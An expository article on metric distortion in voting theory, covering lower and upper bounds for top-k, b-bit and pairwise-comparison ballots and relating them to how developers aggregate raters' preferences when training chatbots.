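# Metric Distortion from Short Preference Ballots, and What It Means for Collecting Feedback on AI

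## Ballots, hidden costs and the definition of distortion

Metric distortion measures how much a group can lose, in the worst case, when someone chooses one option for everybody knowing how people rank the options but not how strongly they feel. It comes from computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting rules and other procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision. It is called "metric" because it treats people and options as points in a space, where an option's cost to a person grows with the distance between them. Whoever runs the vote sees the ballots but not the space. Distortion is the largest factor by which the chosen option's cost to the group can exceed that of the best option, over all the spaces that fit the ballots.

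Most of the theory is about elections, but developers of AI chatbots do something similar when they ask people which of several responses they like best and train a model on the answers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed labellers four machine-written texts and asked them to pick the best. They had first tried asking for absolute scores, which people struggled to give consistently. Picking a favourite was easier, but on two of the tasks even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

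Some of that disagreement is noise, since two of the four texts may be nearly the same, and some of it reflects different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom picked a favourite from four responses to everyday chatbot prompts. Preferences differed widely within every country, along lines such as traditional versus secular values. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One group wants the chatbot to appeal to the user's faith, and another wants a secular reply about healing taking time.

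Suppose a developer needs one default reply to that message and the raters split evenly. The tally doesn't show how strongly they prefer their choices. The raters who picked the secular reply may have liked the religious one almost as much, or they may have found it presumptuous, and the split would be the same. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that when raters really disagree, training on their feedback is no longer just estimation but a way of aggregating preferences, which builds in some trade-off between the groups whether or not the developer chose it. Distortion measures how bad that trade-off can be.

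### Voters, ballots and rules

A voter is anyone whose preferences the organiser collects, usually called a rater when the options are AI responses. A candidate is one of the options, such as a politician, a policy or a chatbot reply. There are n voters and m candidates. A top-k ballot lists a voter's k favourite candidates in order and leaves the rest unranked. In the four-response task above, m is 4 and k is 1.

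A short ballot also gives information about the candidates it leaves out. If there are four candidates, a, b, c and d, and a voter's top-2 ballot lists b and then d, the voter prefers b to d and prefers both of them to a and c. Only the order of a and c is unknown, so the ballot determines five of the six head-to-head comparisons. A top-1 ballot would determine three. With m candidates, a ballot that lists m − 1 of them is equivalent to a complete ranking, because the missing candidate must come last. When there are only two candidates, naming a favourite therefore gives the full order, and any loss is not due to ballot length.

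The collection of all voters' ballots is called the profile. A deterministic rule always picks the same winner for a given profile. A randomised rule returns a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates, and the organiser draws the winner from it. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, treats determinism as a very desirable property because most organisations are wary of leaving important decisions to chance, apart from the occasional coin flip to break a tie. The case for determinism is weaker with chatbots, because a trained language model already samples its reply to any given prompt from a lottery over responses.

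### Distances as costs

A metric is a function d that gives every pair of points a distance and meets three conditions, listed among others by Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Distances are never negative, and every point is at distance 0 from itself. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. And a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

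d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

This is the triangle inequality, and nearly everything in the theory rests on it. (The literature also lets two different points sit at distance 0, so that a voter can coincide with a candidate. Strictly speaking that makes d a pseudometric, and no result here depends on the difference.) Applied twice, the inequality turns into a statement about two voters u and v and two candidates x and y:

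d(v, x) ≤ d(v, y) + d(u, y) + d(u, x)

If u is close to both candidates, the candidates must be close to each other, so v cannot be close to y and far from x. One voter's closeness to both candidates therefore limits how much worse x can be than y for another voter. This assumption is reasonable for positions on a political map but doubtful in places for AI feedback. If an easygoing rater likes both the religious and the secular reply, that is poor evidence that a devout rater could accept the secular one.

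From here on, "metric" always means a distance. In machine learning, the word more commonly means any number that grades a system's output, such as accuracy on a test. The reward model in chatbot training is similar to these grades. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, developers fit a function that gives each response to a prompt a single score, the same for all raters, and higher scores are better. A distance depends on both the rater and the response, so the same response can be close to one rater and far from another. Lower distances are better, and nobody fits or measures them.

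A metric is consistent with a profile if it never contradicts a ballot. Whenever voter v's ballot puts candidate a above candidate b, the metric must have d(v, a) ≤ d(v, b). Ties are allowed. The social cost of a candidate c is its average distance from the voters,

SC(c) = (1/n) · Σ d(v, c), summed over all voters v,

and the social cost of a lottery is the expected social cost of the candidate it draws. Some papers add up the distances without dividing by n, which changes no ratio.

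An organiser who knew the distances could easily find the candidate with the lowest social cost. Kempe says that whether voters can report their distances depends on who is voting. Software agents bargaining over money can probably compute their own costs, but a citizen can hardly state her distance from a politician in an abstract space of positions. Raters seem closer to the citizen, since the labellers failed to give consistent scores to short texts. Kempe adds that for anyone who works from rankings alone, it does not much matter whether the distances are "real" in some deeper sense, because a guarantee that holds for all distances consistent with the rankings also holds for the true ones, if there are any.

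### The rule moves, then the adversary

For a given profile, the distortion of choosing candidate w is

dist(w) = sup SC(w) / SC(c*),

where c* is the candidate with the lowest social cost and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all metrics consistent with the profile. The best candidate c* changes from metric to metric. For a lottery, its expected social cost replaces SC(w). The distortion of a rule is the worst value it produces on any profile. A value of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best candidate. A value of 3 means that the winner can be up to three times as costly as the best candidate, and never more.

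Kempe describes the definition as a game between the rule and an adversary. The adversary first chooses the ballots, and the rule uses them to pick a winner. The adversary then chooses whichever distances fit the ballots and make that winner look as bad as possible. The order matters a great deal because the adversary knows who won when setting the distances. If the rule is randomised, the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

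That leaves the adversary a lot of freedom. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) shows that every profile of complete rankings fits at least one metric, so assuming distances rules out no pattern of votes, not even a cycle in which a majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c and a third prefers c to a. The paper also shows that almost any candidate could be the best one, because the rankings rule out a candidate only if every voter prefers the same rival to it. An organiser who sees only the rankings therefore cannot always find the best candidate, and can only try to choose one whose cost is within a known factor of the best candidate's.

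The factor describes the worst case. Real distances need not be the ones an adversary would choose, so a rule with a distortion of 3 may do far better on ordinary profiles. Cai and colleagues defend the framework on roughly these grounds. They put little weight on any particular space being a true model of the voters, and more on the argument that a rule that does well in every consistent space is unlikely to behave unreasonably. This is a fair reason to value low distortion, but it helps less in interpreting high distortion, which may reflect a contrived set of distances that no real group of people would have.

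### Two voters, two candidates

In the smallest election with any disagreement, voter 1 prefers a to b and voter 2 prefers b to a. In the chatbot case, a might be the religious reply and b the secular one, and each voter would stand for half of the raters. The profile is symmetric, so we can assume the rule picks a; the argument for b is the same with the names swapped.

Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, start by letting the adversary set any costs that agree with the two ballots, with no geometry at all. The adversary makes voter 1 almost indifferent and voter 2 anything but:

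| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a (the winner) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cost of b | ε | 0 | ε/2 |

Here ε is a small positive number. The winner's cost is 1/ε times the cost of b, a ratio that is 100 when ε is 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. A coin toss has an expected cost of (1 + ε)/4, which is (1 + ε)/(2ε) times the cost of b. That ratio is 50.5 when ε is 0.01 and also grows without limit. With unrestricted costs, every rule has infinite distortion, so distortion cannot be used to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

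The triangle inequality rules out this table. Voter 1 is at distance 0 from a and ε from b, so the two candidates are at most ε apart. Voter 2 is at the same point as b, so she is at most ε from a, yet the table puts her at distance 1. To put voter 2 far from a, the adversary has to move the candidates apart, and then any voter who prefers a is also far from b.

The adversary does best by placing voter 2 at b and voter 1 halfway between the candidates. Let Δ be the distance from a to b. Voter 1's cost is Δ/2 for either candidate, a tie that her ballot permits. Voter 2's cost is Δ for a and 0 for b. The average cost is therefore 3Δ/4 for a and Δ/4 for b, a ratio of 3.

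No consistent metric is worse, and the proof takes three lines. Voter 1 prefers a, so d(1, a) ≤ d(1, b). By the two-voter form of the triangle inequality,

d(2, a) ≤ d(2, b) + d(1, b) + d(1, a) ≤ d(2, b) + 2·d(1, b).

Voter 1's own cost for a is at most d(1, b). Adding this gives a total for a of at most d(2, b) + 3·d(1, b), which is at most three times the total for b.

If a rule picks b instead, the mirror image of the same metric also gives a distortion of 3, so every deterministic rule has a distortion of 3 on this profile and none can guarantee less in general. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved this bound with the same construction for n voters, half on each side. They also showed that, with two candidates, the cost of a winner backed by a share p of the voters is at most 2/p − 1 times the loser's cost. This limit is 3 at an even split and falls to about 1.22 when 90% of the voters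 back the winner. A majority vote between two candidates therefore has the lowest worst-case distortion a deterministic rule can achieve.

A fair coin does better on the tied profile. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, uses the same pair of metrics to show this. One candidate costs Δ/4 and the other 3Δ/4, so the expected cost is Δ/2, twice the minimum. The adversary cannot raise this ratio, because neither candidate ever costs more than three times the other, and the average of 1 and 3 is 2. A biased coin is worse. If the lottery picks a with probability p, the ratio is 1 + 2p under the metric that favours b and 3 − 2p under its mirror image. The adversary picks the metric with the larger ratio, which is 2 when p = 1/2 and higher otherwise. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, used this argument to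 show that no randomised rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.

When two candidates split the vote unevenly, Anshelevich and Postl keep the distortion to at most 2 by making each candidate's probability of winning proportional to the square of its vote count. A candidate with two thirds of the votes then wins with probability 4/5, and the distortion on that profile is 1.8.

The coin lowers the expected cost, but on the tied profile it still picks the worse candidate half the time, and the group's cost is then 3 times what it would have been with the better one. For a chatbot that answers the same kind of message many thousands of times, the average over draws is close to what users as a group will experience. A committee that votes once on a single policy gets only one draw, so it may be left with the worse candidate.

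### The benchmark of 3 and the price of a full ranking

The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 2006, when Procaccia and Rosenschein defined distortion for voters with hidden utilities that need not come from distances. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl introduced the metric version in 2015. Besides the lower bound of 3, they proved that Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head majority wins, has distortion at most 5 for any number of candidates. They conjectured that some deterministic rule would reach 3, and in 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found one that works from complete rankings. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) still gives 3 as the optimum, which makes it the benchmark for every shorter ballot. If the best deterministic rule for top-k ballots has distortion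 above 3, the excess comes from voters leaving candidates off their lists, not from rankings hiding intensity.

Organisers accept that risk because complete rankings demand a lot of voters. A voter who ranks twenty candidates has to form a view of all twenty, including many she would never choose. Sun and Zhu cite this mental burden, along with the amount of communication, as the reason real elections use shorter ballots. New York City asks for a top five and San Francisco for a top ten. Raters of AI responses must also read every response before they can rank it. Offering four responses to one prompt spreads the effort of reading that prompt over more options, as Ziegler and colleagues noted, but the responses themselves take time to read, and Zhang and colleagues report that feedback datasets typically offer four at most. The communication burden can be measured in bits, the yes-or-no digits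 a voter's message needs. There are m possible first choices but m! possible complete rankings, where m! is the product of all whole numbers up to m. With twenty candidates, a first choice takes about 4.3 bits, a top-2 ballot 8.6 and a complete ranking 61. In general, Chen and colleagues put the total for n voters at the order of n·m·log m bits for complete rankings, while first choices alone need only the order of n·log m. Bits are an imperfect measure of effort, and Kempe, who uses them that way, concedes that a voter may have to work out her whole ranking before she can send even a short message about it. Short ballots can also weaken the feedback. *A Survey of Large Language Models (2023)* warns that having labellers select only the best output disregards all the others, which can leave the feedback incomplete or inaccurate.

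## Why top-k ballots can mislead any rule that names one winner

A deterministic rule can keep distortion to at most 3 when voters submit complete rankings, however many candidates there are. With top-k ballots, no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 2m/k − 1, where m is the number of candidates, so for a fixed k the bound grows linearly with m. Fain and colleagues showed this linear growth for constant k, and Kempe then proved the bound for lists of any length. Sun and Zhu later found a shorter proof that uses one profile and three points on a line.

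### The cyclic profile

The example has m candidates arranged in a circle and m voters, both numbered from 0 to m − 1. Voter i ranks k candidates, starting with candidate i and continuing around the circle in increasing order, with 0 following m − 1. With four candidates and k = 2, the ballots are (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 0). The example also works with more voters if equal numbers cast each ballot.

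Every candidate appears on exactly k of the m ballots, once in each position. Each candidate therefore has a ballot share of k/m, and the ballots give no reason to prefer one over another. A deterministic rule must still pick a winner, which we call w.

The adversary, who knows w, now places all the voters and candidates on a line. Candidate w goes at 1, and every other candidate goes at 0. Voters who left w off their ballots also go at 0, and voters who listed w go at 1/2.

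These distances fit the ballots. A voter at 0 is at distance 0 from everyone she listed, so no candidate she left out can be closer. Her ballot leaves open whether w is her last choice, and the adversary exploits this. A voter at 1/2 is equally far from all the candidates, and ties are consistent with any ballot. The triangle inequality holds because all the points lie on a line.

A share 1 − k/m of the voters bear a cost of 1 for w, and the remaining share k/m bear a cost of 1/2. For any other candidate c, the first group's cost is 0 and the second group's is 1/2. So

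SC(w) = (1 − k/m) + (1/2)·(k/m) = 1 − k/(2m),

SC(c) = k/(2m),

and the ratio is 2m/k − 1. Had the rule named a different winner, the adversary would have put that candidate at 1 instead, with the same result. With m = 2 and k = 1, the construction is the tied two-candidate election again, and the ratio is 3.

The same placement works for other profiles. Sun and Zhu show that if a share t of the ballots list the winner, the distortion of choosing that winner is at least 2/t − 1. An organiser can therefore calculate a lower bound from the actual ballots. If the most-listed candidate appears on 40% of them, every choice of winner has a distortion of at least 4. If a candidate appears on 80%, the lower bound for choosing that candidate is only 1.5, although another metric may give a higher distortion. Each ballot lists k of the m candidates, so the average candidate appears on a share k/m of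 the ballots, and the most-listed candidate appears on at least that share. The bound for the most-listed candidate is highest in the cyclic profile, because every candidate there appears on exactly k/m of the ballots.

### Near-copies and lukewarm supporters

The adversary's metric resembles vote splitting, a familiar problem in real elections. It puts all the losing candidates at a single point, which makes them copies of one another, and the voters who want that position have split their support among them.

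Chatbot replies could split votes in the same way, since several replies sampled from one model may be near-copies. Suppose a developer offers four replies to the grieving user. Three are rewordings of the same secular message and one is religious. Each is the favourite of a quarter of the raters, so the vote is a four-way tie. If the developer picks the religious reply, three quarters of the raters get a reply far from what they wanted, although any of the other three would have suited them. The formula gives a distortion of 7.

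A ratio of 7 also requires that the raters who picked the religious reply hardly cared. If they sit at that reply's point instead of halfway to the secular replies, the winner's average distance from the raters is 3/4, each secular reply's is 1/4, and the ratio falls to 3. With m candidates and first choices only, the same change lowers the ratio from 2m − 1 to m − 1. So roughly half of the bound comes from assuming lukewarm supporters, which is easy to doubt. The growth with m comes from the near-copies, which seem much less contrived.

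### How long the lists have to be

With ten candidates, the cyclic profile gives these figures:

| Ballot length k | Share of voters who omit the winner | Winner's cost | Cost of any other candidate | Lower bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |

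Adding a second name to the ballot lowers the bound by ten, from 19 to 9, while adding a fifth lowers it by only one. Beyond five names, the formula gives a value below 3, so the general bound of 3 for deterministic rules applies instead. Known rules match the bound exactly for ballots with one or two names, but it is still open whether any rule matches it for longer lists.

To see what a given guarantee requires, we can turn the formula round. A rule with distortion at most D needs 2m/k − 1 ≤ D, and therefore

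k ≥ 2m/(D + 1).

To keep distortion to at most 9, every voter has to list at least a fifth of the candidates, and to keep it to at most 5, at least a third, which is 34 names when there are 100 candidates. If the ballot length is fixed, the lower bound on distortion rises as candidates are added. For New York City's top-five ballot, it is 3 with ten candidates, 7 with twenty and 19 with fifty.

To keep distortion below a constant as the number of candidates grows, voters must therefore rank at least a constant fraction of them. Ranking a constant fraction is also enough, which Kempe points out is not obvious, since the best candidate may be missing from most of the lists. The best general guarantee for top-k ballots comes from *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021), whose rule has distortion at most 6m/k + 1 when each voter ranks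 k of the m candidates. If every voter ranks a third of the candidates, distortion is at most 19, however many candidates there are.

### Reporting other positions

Asking about different parts of the ranking, such as each voter's second and fifth choices or her first and last, does not help. Kempe proved that for any set of k positions, the same for all voters, if voters report only which candidates hold those positions, the distortion of a deterministic rule is still at least 2m/k − 1.

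Suppose first that the last position is not among the k. Kempe's profile contains every possible report equally often, so each candidate again appears in a share k/m of the reports. With ten candidates and two reported positions, for example, each candidate appears in 18 of the 90 possible reports. Since last place is not reported, a voter who leaves out the winner may have ranked that candidate last. The adversary can therefore use the same three points on a line.

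The adversary can also get around veto ballots, on which each voter names only her least favourite candidate. A voter who has named z last cannot be placed next to z and far from w, so Kempe adds a decoy candidate so far from everybody that all the voters rank him last. No rule with bounded distortion can elect the decoy, so the reported last places contain no useful information. That leaves an election with m − 1 candidates and k − 1 informative positions, which raises the bound to 2(m − 1)/(k − 1) − 1.

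For a pure veto ballot, k − 1 is zero. The ballots then give the rule no information about how voters feel about the remaining candidates, so its distortion is unbounded when the original election has three or more candidates. If ballots list both a first and a last choice among ten candidates, removing the decoy leaves nine candidates and a first choice among them, so the bound is 17. Adding a last choice to a first-choice ballot therefore lowers the bound only from 19 to 17, whereas adding a second choice lowers the achievable distortion to 9.

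### Messages of b bits

Voters don't have to name candidates at all. An organiser could devise a code in which each message stands for some large family of rankings, chosen to be as informative as possible about who should win. Kempe's most general theorem covers all such schemes. Each voter sends b bits, so there are M = 2^b possible messages. Every ranking corresponds to exactly one message, all voters use the same code, and they send their messages in a single round. Under these conditions every deterministic rule has distortion at least

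(2m − 4)/b − 1.

Each ranking must have exactly one message so that the organiser learns only about rankings. If a voter could choose between several messages, her choice might depend on how strongly she feels, and the organiser would also learn about distances.

Distortion can be bounded only if each message identifies the voter's first choice. Suppose instead that a voter could send the same message whether their favourite is x or y, and that every voter sends it. If the rule elects x, all the voters could be located at y, with every other candidate at distance 1. The average distance from the voters is then 1 for the winner and 0 for y, so the distortion is unbounded. If the rule elects anyone else, the same argument applies with all the voters at x.

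This small result matters for forms that ask people to tick a fixed number of options they like, without ordering them. Frank and Peters (2026) recall in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* that telling voters to approve their top few candidates leads to unbounded distortion. If every rater ticks the same two replies, nobody can tell from the ticks whether one is everyone's favourite and the other far worse. The order of the names on a top-k ballot therefore matters, as well as their number.

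Kempe proves the b-bit bound by induction on the number of candidates. For each candidate, he considers the messages that a voter who ranks this candidate last could send. He fixes a threshold γ between 0 and 1 and splits the argument into two cases.

In the first case, every candidate could be last under at least a share 1 − γ of the messages. The adversary creates one voter for each message, and the rule picks a winner w. The adversary then places the voters whose messages allow w to be last beside the other candidates, and places the rest halfway between w and the others. At most a share γ of the voters are halfway, so the ratio is at least 2/γ − 1, where γ replaces the ballot share k/m.

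In the second case, there is a candidate x whose being last is compatible with at most a share 1 − γ of the messages. The adversary makes x every voter's last choice and places x very far away, as with the decoy. Electing x would then cause very high distortion, so the rule must choose another candidate. Having x last also rules out at least a share γ of the messages voters could send. The same two cases then apply to the smaller election.

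If the second case keeps recurring, two candidates eventually remain, and at most M·(1 − γ)^(m−2) messages. Kempe chooses γ so that this number equals 1. With a single message the voters cannot express a preference between the last two candidates, and the distortion is unbounded. Otherwise the first case occurs somewhere along the way, with a ratio of at least 2/γ − 1. Solving for γ gives

γ = 1 − M^(−1/(m−2)) ≤ ln M/(m − 2),

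and so the distortion is at least (2m − 4)/ln M − 1. Since ln M is about 0.69·b, the simpler formula with b in the denominator follows.

### A logarithmic gap

The general theorem for b-bit ballots gives a weaker bound than the theorem for lists. With 100 candidates, a first choice takes 7 bits, so the general theorem gives a lower bound of 27, while the bound for top-1 ballots is 199. A list of k names takes roughly k·log m bits (logs are base 2), so the general bound is about 2m/(k·log m), which is smaller than 2m/k by a factor of log m.

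The stronger bound is settled for ballots that list names, but it may not hold for other ways of encoding a ranking. With 1,000 candidates and a target distortion of 5, top-k ballots would need at least 334 names, or more than 3,200 bits per voter. The general theorem requires only 333 bits, about a third of a bit per candidate, so another code might give the same guarantee with a much shorter message. Kempe left two possibilities open in 2020. Either the stronger bound holds for all codes, which he expected would take a deeper understanding of how rankings can be grouped to prove, or some rule achieves constant distortion with a constant number of bits per candidate.

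The gap still appears to be open. Chen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite Kempe's bound in its original form and mention no improvement. Frank and Peters come close to the second possibility. Their method achieves a distortion of about 4.24 with about one bit per candidate, but it needs a second round because voters must first learn how many first choices each candidate received.

Voters can also be asked for pairwise comparisons, each of which gives one bit by showing which of two candidates the voter prefers. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, by Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, studies rules that ask each voter t comparisons, which may differ between voters. If nobody's questions can depend on other people's answers, the distortion of a deterministic rule is at least of the order of (m/t)², and the best known method comes within a factor of log² t of that. According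 to Frank and Peters, it was still open in August 2026 whether a number of comparisons proportional to m is enough for constant distortion. A method that achieved this with the same procedure for every voter would also answer Kempe's question, because each voter's answers would form a message with a constant number of bits per candidate.

Kempe's theorem assumes that all voters use the same code. He defends this by arguing that people rarely accept voting systems that treat voters differently from the start. The assumption matters because, in his own example, a very large electorate can reach a distortion close to 5 with one bit per voter if the organiser asks each voter to compare one randomly chosen pair of candidates. Ebadian and colleagues show that if a deterministic procedure chooses the pairs instead, t comparisons per voter leave a distortion of at least m/t − 1, even if later questions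 depend on earlier answers. Their proof finds a candidate about whom the organiser has asked few voters, then places those voters halfway between that candidate and the others, and everyone else at one end.

### Any two of three properties

Kempe presents his results as a conflict between three things an organiser might want: low distortion, little communication and no randomness. Low distortion here means a guarantee that does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

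A voting rule can have any two of these three properties: little communication, no randomness, and distortion that stays bounded as the number of candidates m grows. Random Dictatorship, which returns the first choice of a voter drawn at random, needs little communication and has expected distortion below 3. Copeland's rule uses no randomness and has distortion at most 5, but it needs a complete ranking from every voter. Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, uses no randomness and needs only one name per voter, but its distortion is 2m − 1.

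The b-bit theorem excludes all three together in a single round. If b is fixed, or grows more slowly than m, the lower bound (2m − 4)/b − 1 grows without limit for any code and any rule. The logarithmic gap leaves some doubt about how much communication constant distortion requires. The theorem does not exclude constant distortion from messages with a constant number of bits per candidate, which would be shorter than complete rankings but much longer than a first choice. It also does not cover protocols that ask voters further questions in later rounds, and some of these achieve constant distortion with short messages.

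Even with more rounds, a deterministic rule still needs information from many voters. Chen and colleagues prove that a deterministic protocol with distortion at most α needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total in the worst case, even with two candidates and unlimited rounds. In that worst case, the voters who have revealed their preference are almost halfway between the two candidates, and everyone else is beside the loser. For a distortion of 3, a deterministic protocol needs at least half of the voters to reveal which candidate they prefer, whereas Random Dictatorship needs only one voter's first choice.

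## The best deterministic rules for short ballots

When voters name only a favourite, plurality is the best deterministic rule. If a share f of the voters rank w first, the distortion of electing w is exactly 2/f − 1. The near-copies metric gives at least this distortion, because f is also w's ballot share. The distortion cannot be higher, because everyone who ranks w first prefers w to every other candidate, including the best one, so the two-candidate bound applies.

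A winner with 40% of the first choices therefore has a distortion of 4, and one with 20% has a distortion of 9. Distortion falls as f rises, so the plurality winner is the best available choice on every top-1 profile, not only in the worst case. With m candidates, at least one must have 1/m or more of the first choices, so plurality's distortion never exceeds 2m − 1, the distortion on the cyclic profile.

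A good rule for longer ballots has to use the order in which voters rank the candidates. Electing the candidate who appears on the most ballots can go badly wrong. Suppose 99 voters out of 100 list a and then b, and the last voter lists b and then c. Candidate b is on every ballot and wins, although 99% of the voters prefer a. If those 99 voters are all located at a and the last voter is halfway between a and b, the distortion is 199.

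### Copeland's rule with a lower threshold

Copeland's rule counts head-to-head majorities, which nobody can work out when most voters leave out both candidates. Kempe adapts the rule by asking for much less than a majority. His version has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from x to y if at least a share k/(3m) of all voters have ballots that put x above y.
2. Keep only the candidates who appear on at least a share 2k/(3m) of the ballots.
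3. Elect the kept candidate with the most arrows to other kept candidates.

With ten candidates and top-2 ballots, an arrow requires 6.7% of the voters, and a candidate must be on 13.3% of the ballots to be kept. Two candidates can have arrows in both directions, or none if few voters list either of them.

The winner w can reach every other candidate by following at most three arrows. To see why, take two kept candidates x and y. At least 2k/(3m) of the voters list x, and each of them puts either x above y or y above x. At least k/(3m) of the voters must therefore share one of these two orders, so there is at least one arrow between x and y.

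So w can reach every kept candidate in at most two arrows. If w could not reach y that way, y would point to w and to every kept candidate that w points to. But then y would point to more kept candidates than w does, and w would not have won.

The third arrow leads to the discarded candidates. The most-listed candidate x is on at least a share k/m of the ballots, and each discarded candidate is on a share smaller than 2k/(3m). So for each discarded candidate, at least a share k/(3m) of the voters list x but not that candidate, which gives x an arrow to that candidate. Since w reaches x in at most two arrows, it reaches every candidate in at most three.

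### What a chain of arrows costs

If there is an arrow from x to y, the same two-candidate bound shows that the cost of x is at most 6m/k − 1 times the cost of y. Multiplying the factors along three arrows gives a very poor guarantee. With ten candidates and top-2 ballots, each factor is 29, so the product is 29³ = 24,389.

Kempe avoids the multiplication by looking at the distance d between w and the best candidate c*. If d is large, at least one arrow on the path must cover a fair part of it. The voters behind that arrow prefer the candidate at its start, so they cannot be too close to the candidate at its end. Kempe shows that, for a suitably chosen arrow, these voters are at least d/26 from c*. They make up at least k/(3m) of the electorate, so the total distance from voters to c* is also substantial. This gives a distortion of at most 79m/k, or 395 in the example.

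Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, found a sharper way to add up the arrows. The adversary's search for the worst distances is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The quantity is the winner's cost when the cost of c* is fixed at 1, and the constraints come from the ballots and the triangle inequality. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose permitted solutions each give an upper bound on the first. Kempe interprets the dual as a flow that starts with one unit at w for every voter and ends at c*. Each voter has a total. Moving flow down a voter's ranking adds nothing to her total, but moving it from one voter to another adds to both of theirs. The largest total for any voter, including the flow that reaches c* through her, is an upper bound on the distortion.

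Suppose a quarter of the voters prefer w to c*. The other three quarters cannot send their units down their own rankings, so they pass them to the first group. Each voter in that group receives three units from others, adds her own and sends four to c*. The three units received plus the four sent give 7, which is the familiar 2/p − 1 for p = 1/4. Kempe's method also gives a bound of 4/p − 1 on the ratio for a chain of three arrows, each supported by a share p of the voters. With p = k/(3m), the bound for the same voting rule falls from 79m/k to 12m/k − 1, which is 59 in the example.

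Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, with the same threshold of p = k/(3m), some candidate can always reach all the others in at most two arrows. This gives a bound of 2/p + 1, which is 6m/k + 1. They first set aside every candidate who has no arrow in either direction with at least one rival. Each of these candidates is on at most 2k/(3m) of the ballots, so a widely listed candidate x has arrows to all of them. Every pair of the remaining candidates has an arrow between them, so some candidate w reaches all the others in this group in at most two arrows.

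The hard case is when w needs two arrows to reach x and a third to reach a candidate who was set aside. The proof shows that either w has another short route, or x or one of the candidates set aside can reach everyone in two arrows. In the ten-candidate example, the guarantee becomes 31, still far above the lower bound of 9.

Anagnostides and colleagues also identified a possible way to prove a distortion bound of 4m/k − 1. They conjecture that the organiser can always find a candidate a and a group containing at least a share k/m of the voters, whose members can be matched with one another so that each likes a at least as much as her partner's first choice. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved this for complete rankings, where the group is the whole electorate, and their rule's distortion of 3 follows from it. If the conjecture holds for shorter ballots, a would have a distortion of at most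 3 within the group, and allowing for the voters outside it would raise the bound to 4m/k − 1.

These guarantees assume that voters' preferences come from distances. In case they don't, an organiser might also want a rule with finite utilitarian distortion, which compares total utilities instead. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) shows that any such deterministic rule has a metric distortion at least proportional to m − k + 1. When each voter ranks half of the candidates, this lower bound grows with m, whereas 6m/k + 1 stays at 13.

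### Computing the best winner for given ballots

The linear program also gives a voting rule. For each possible winner w and each possible best candidate c, the organiser solves the program and records the worst ratio. The largest ratio for w is its exact distortion on the ballots received, and the organiser elects the candidate with the lowest distortion. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala proposed this for complete rankings, and Anagnostides and colleagues point out that it works for incomplete ballots of any kind. No deterministic rule can do better on any profile, so every upper bound above also holds for this one. The computation does not give a formula for the rule's worst-case distortion over all profiles.

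Anagnostides and colleagues used the rule to see how distortion falls as ballots get longer. They drew uniformly random rankings for 50 voters and between four and ten candidates, and found no real improvement from including the bottom half of each ranking. As the researchers acknowledge, real voters' rankings are not uniformly random, so this is only weak evidence for letting voters stop halfway.

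Their test used real votes from the Eurovision Song Contest finals of 2004 to 2008, in which each country ranked ten of 24 or 25 songs. Every year, the actual winner had the lowest distortion, between 1.18 and 1.41. The worst-case lower bound for 24 candidates and top-10 ballots is 3.8. Part of the difference comes from treating each finalist country as located at its own song, which restricts the adversary. The votes were also spread much less evenly over the candidates than in the cyclic profile.

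### Biased metrics

Reducing the number of metrics the adversary might use makes it easier to find the worst case exactly. Charikar and Ramakrishnan did this in 2022 with what they called biased metrics. Cai and colleagues explain that these describe a worst case with just m numbers, which are the distances of the m candidates from the best one.

Let x_c be the distance from candidate c to c*, so that x_c is 0 for c* itself. These numbers, together with the ballots, restrict where a voter v can be. If her ballot puts a above b, then

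x_a ≤ d(v, a) + d(v, c*) ≤ d(v, b) + d(v, c*) ≤ x_b + 2·d(v, c*),

so her distance from c* is at least (x_a − x_b)/2. And if her ballot puts w above b, then

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, b) ≤ d(v, c*) + x_b,

so w can be at most x_b further from her than c* is. The limit x_w also applies, by the triangle inequality.

The adversary wants voters to be close to c* and much further from w. Given the values x_a, a biased metric makes each voter's distance from c* as small as possible and her extra distance from w as large as possible. Voter v's distance from c* is y_v, which is half the largest value of x_a − x_b over all pairs with a above b on her ballot, or 0 if none is positive. Her distance from w is y_v + z_v, where z_v is the smallest x_b among w itself and the candidates her ballot puts below w.

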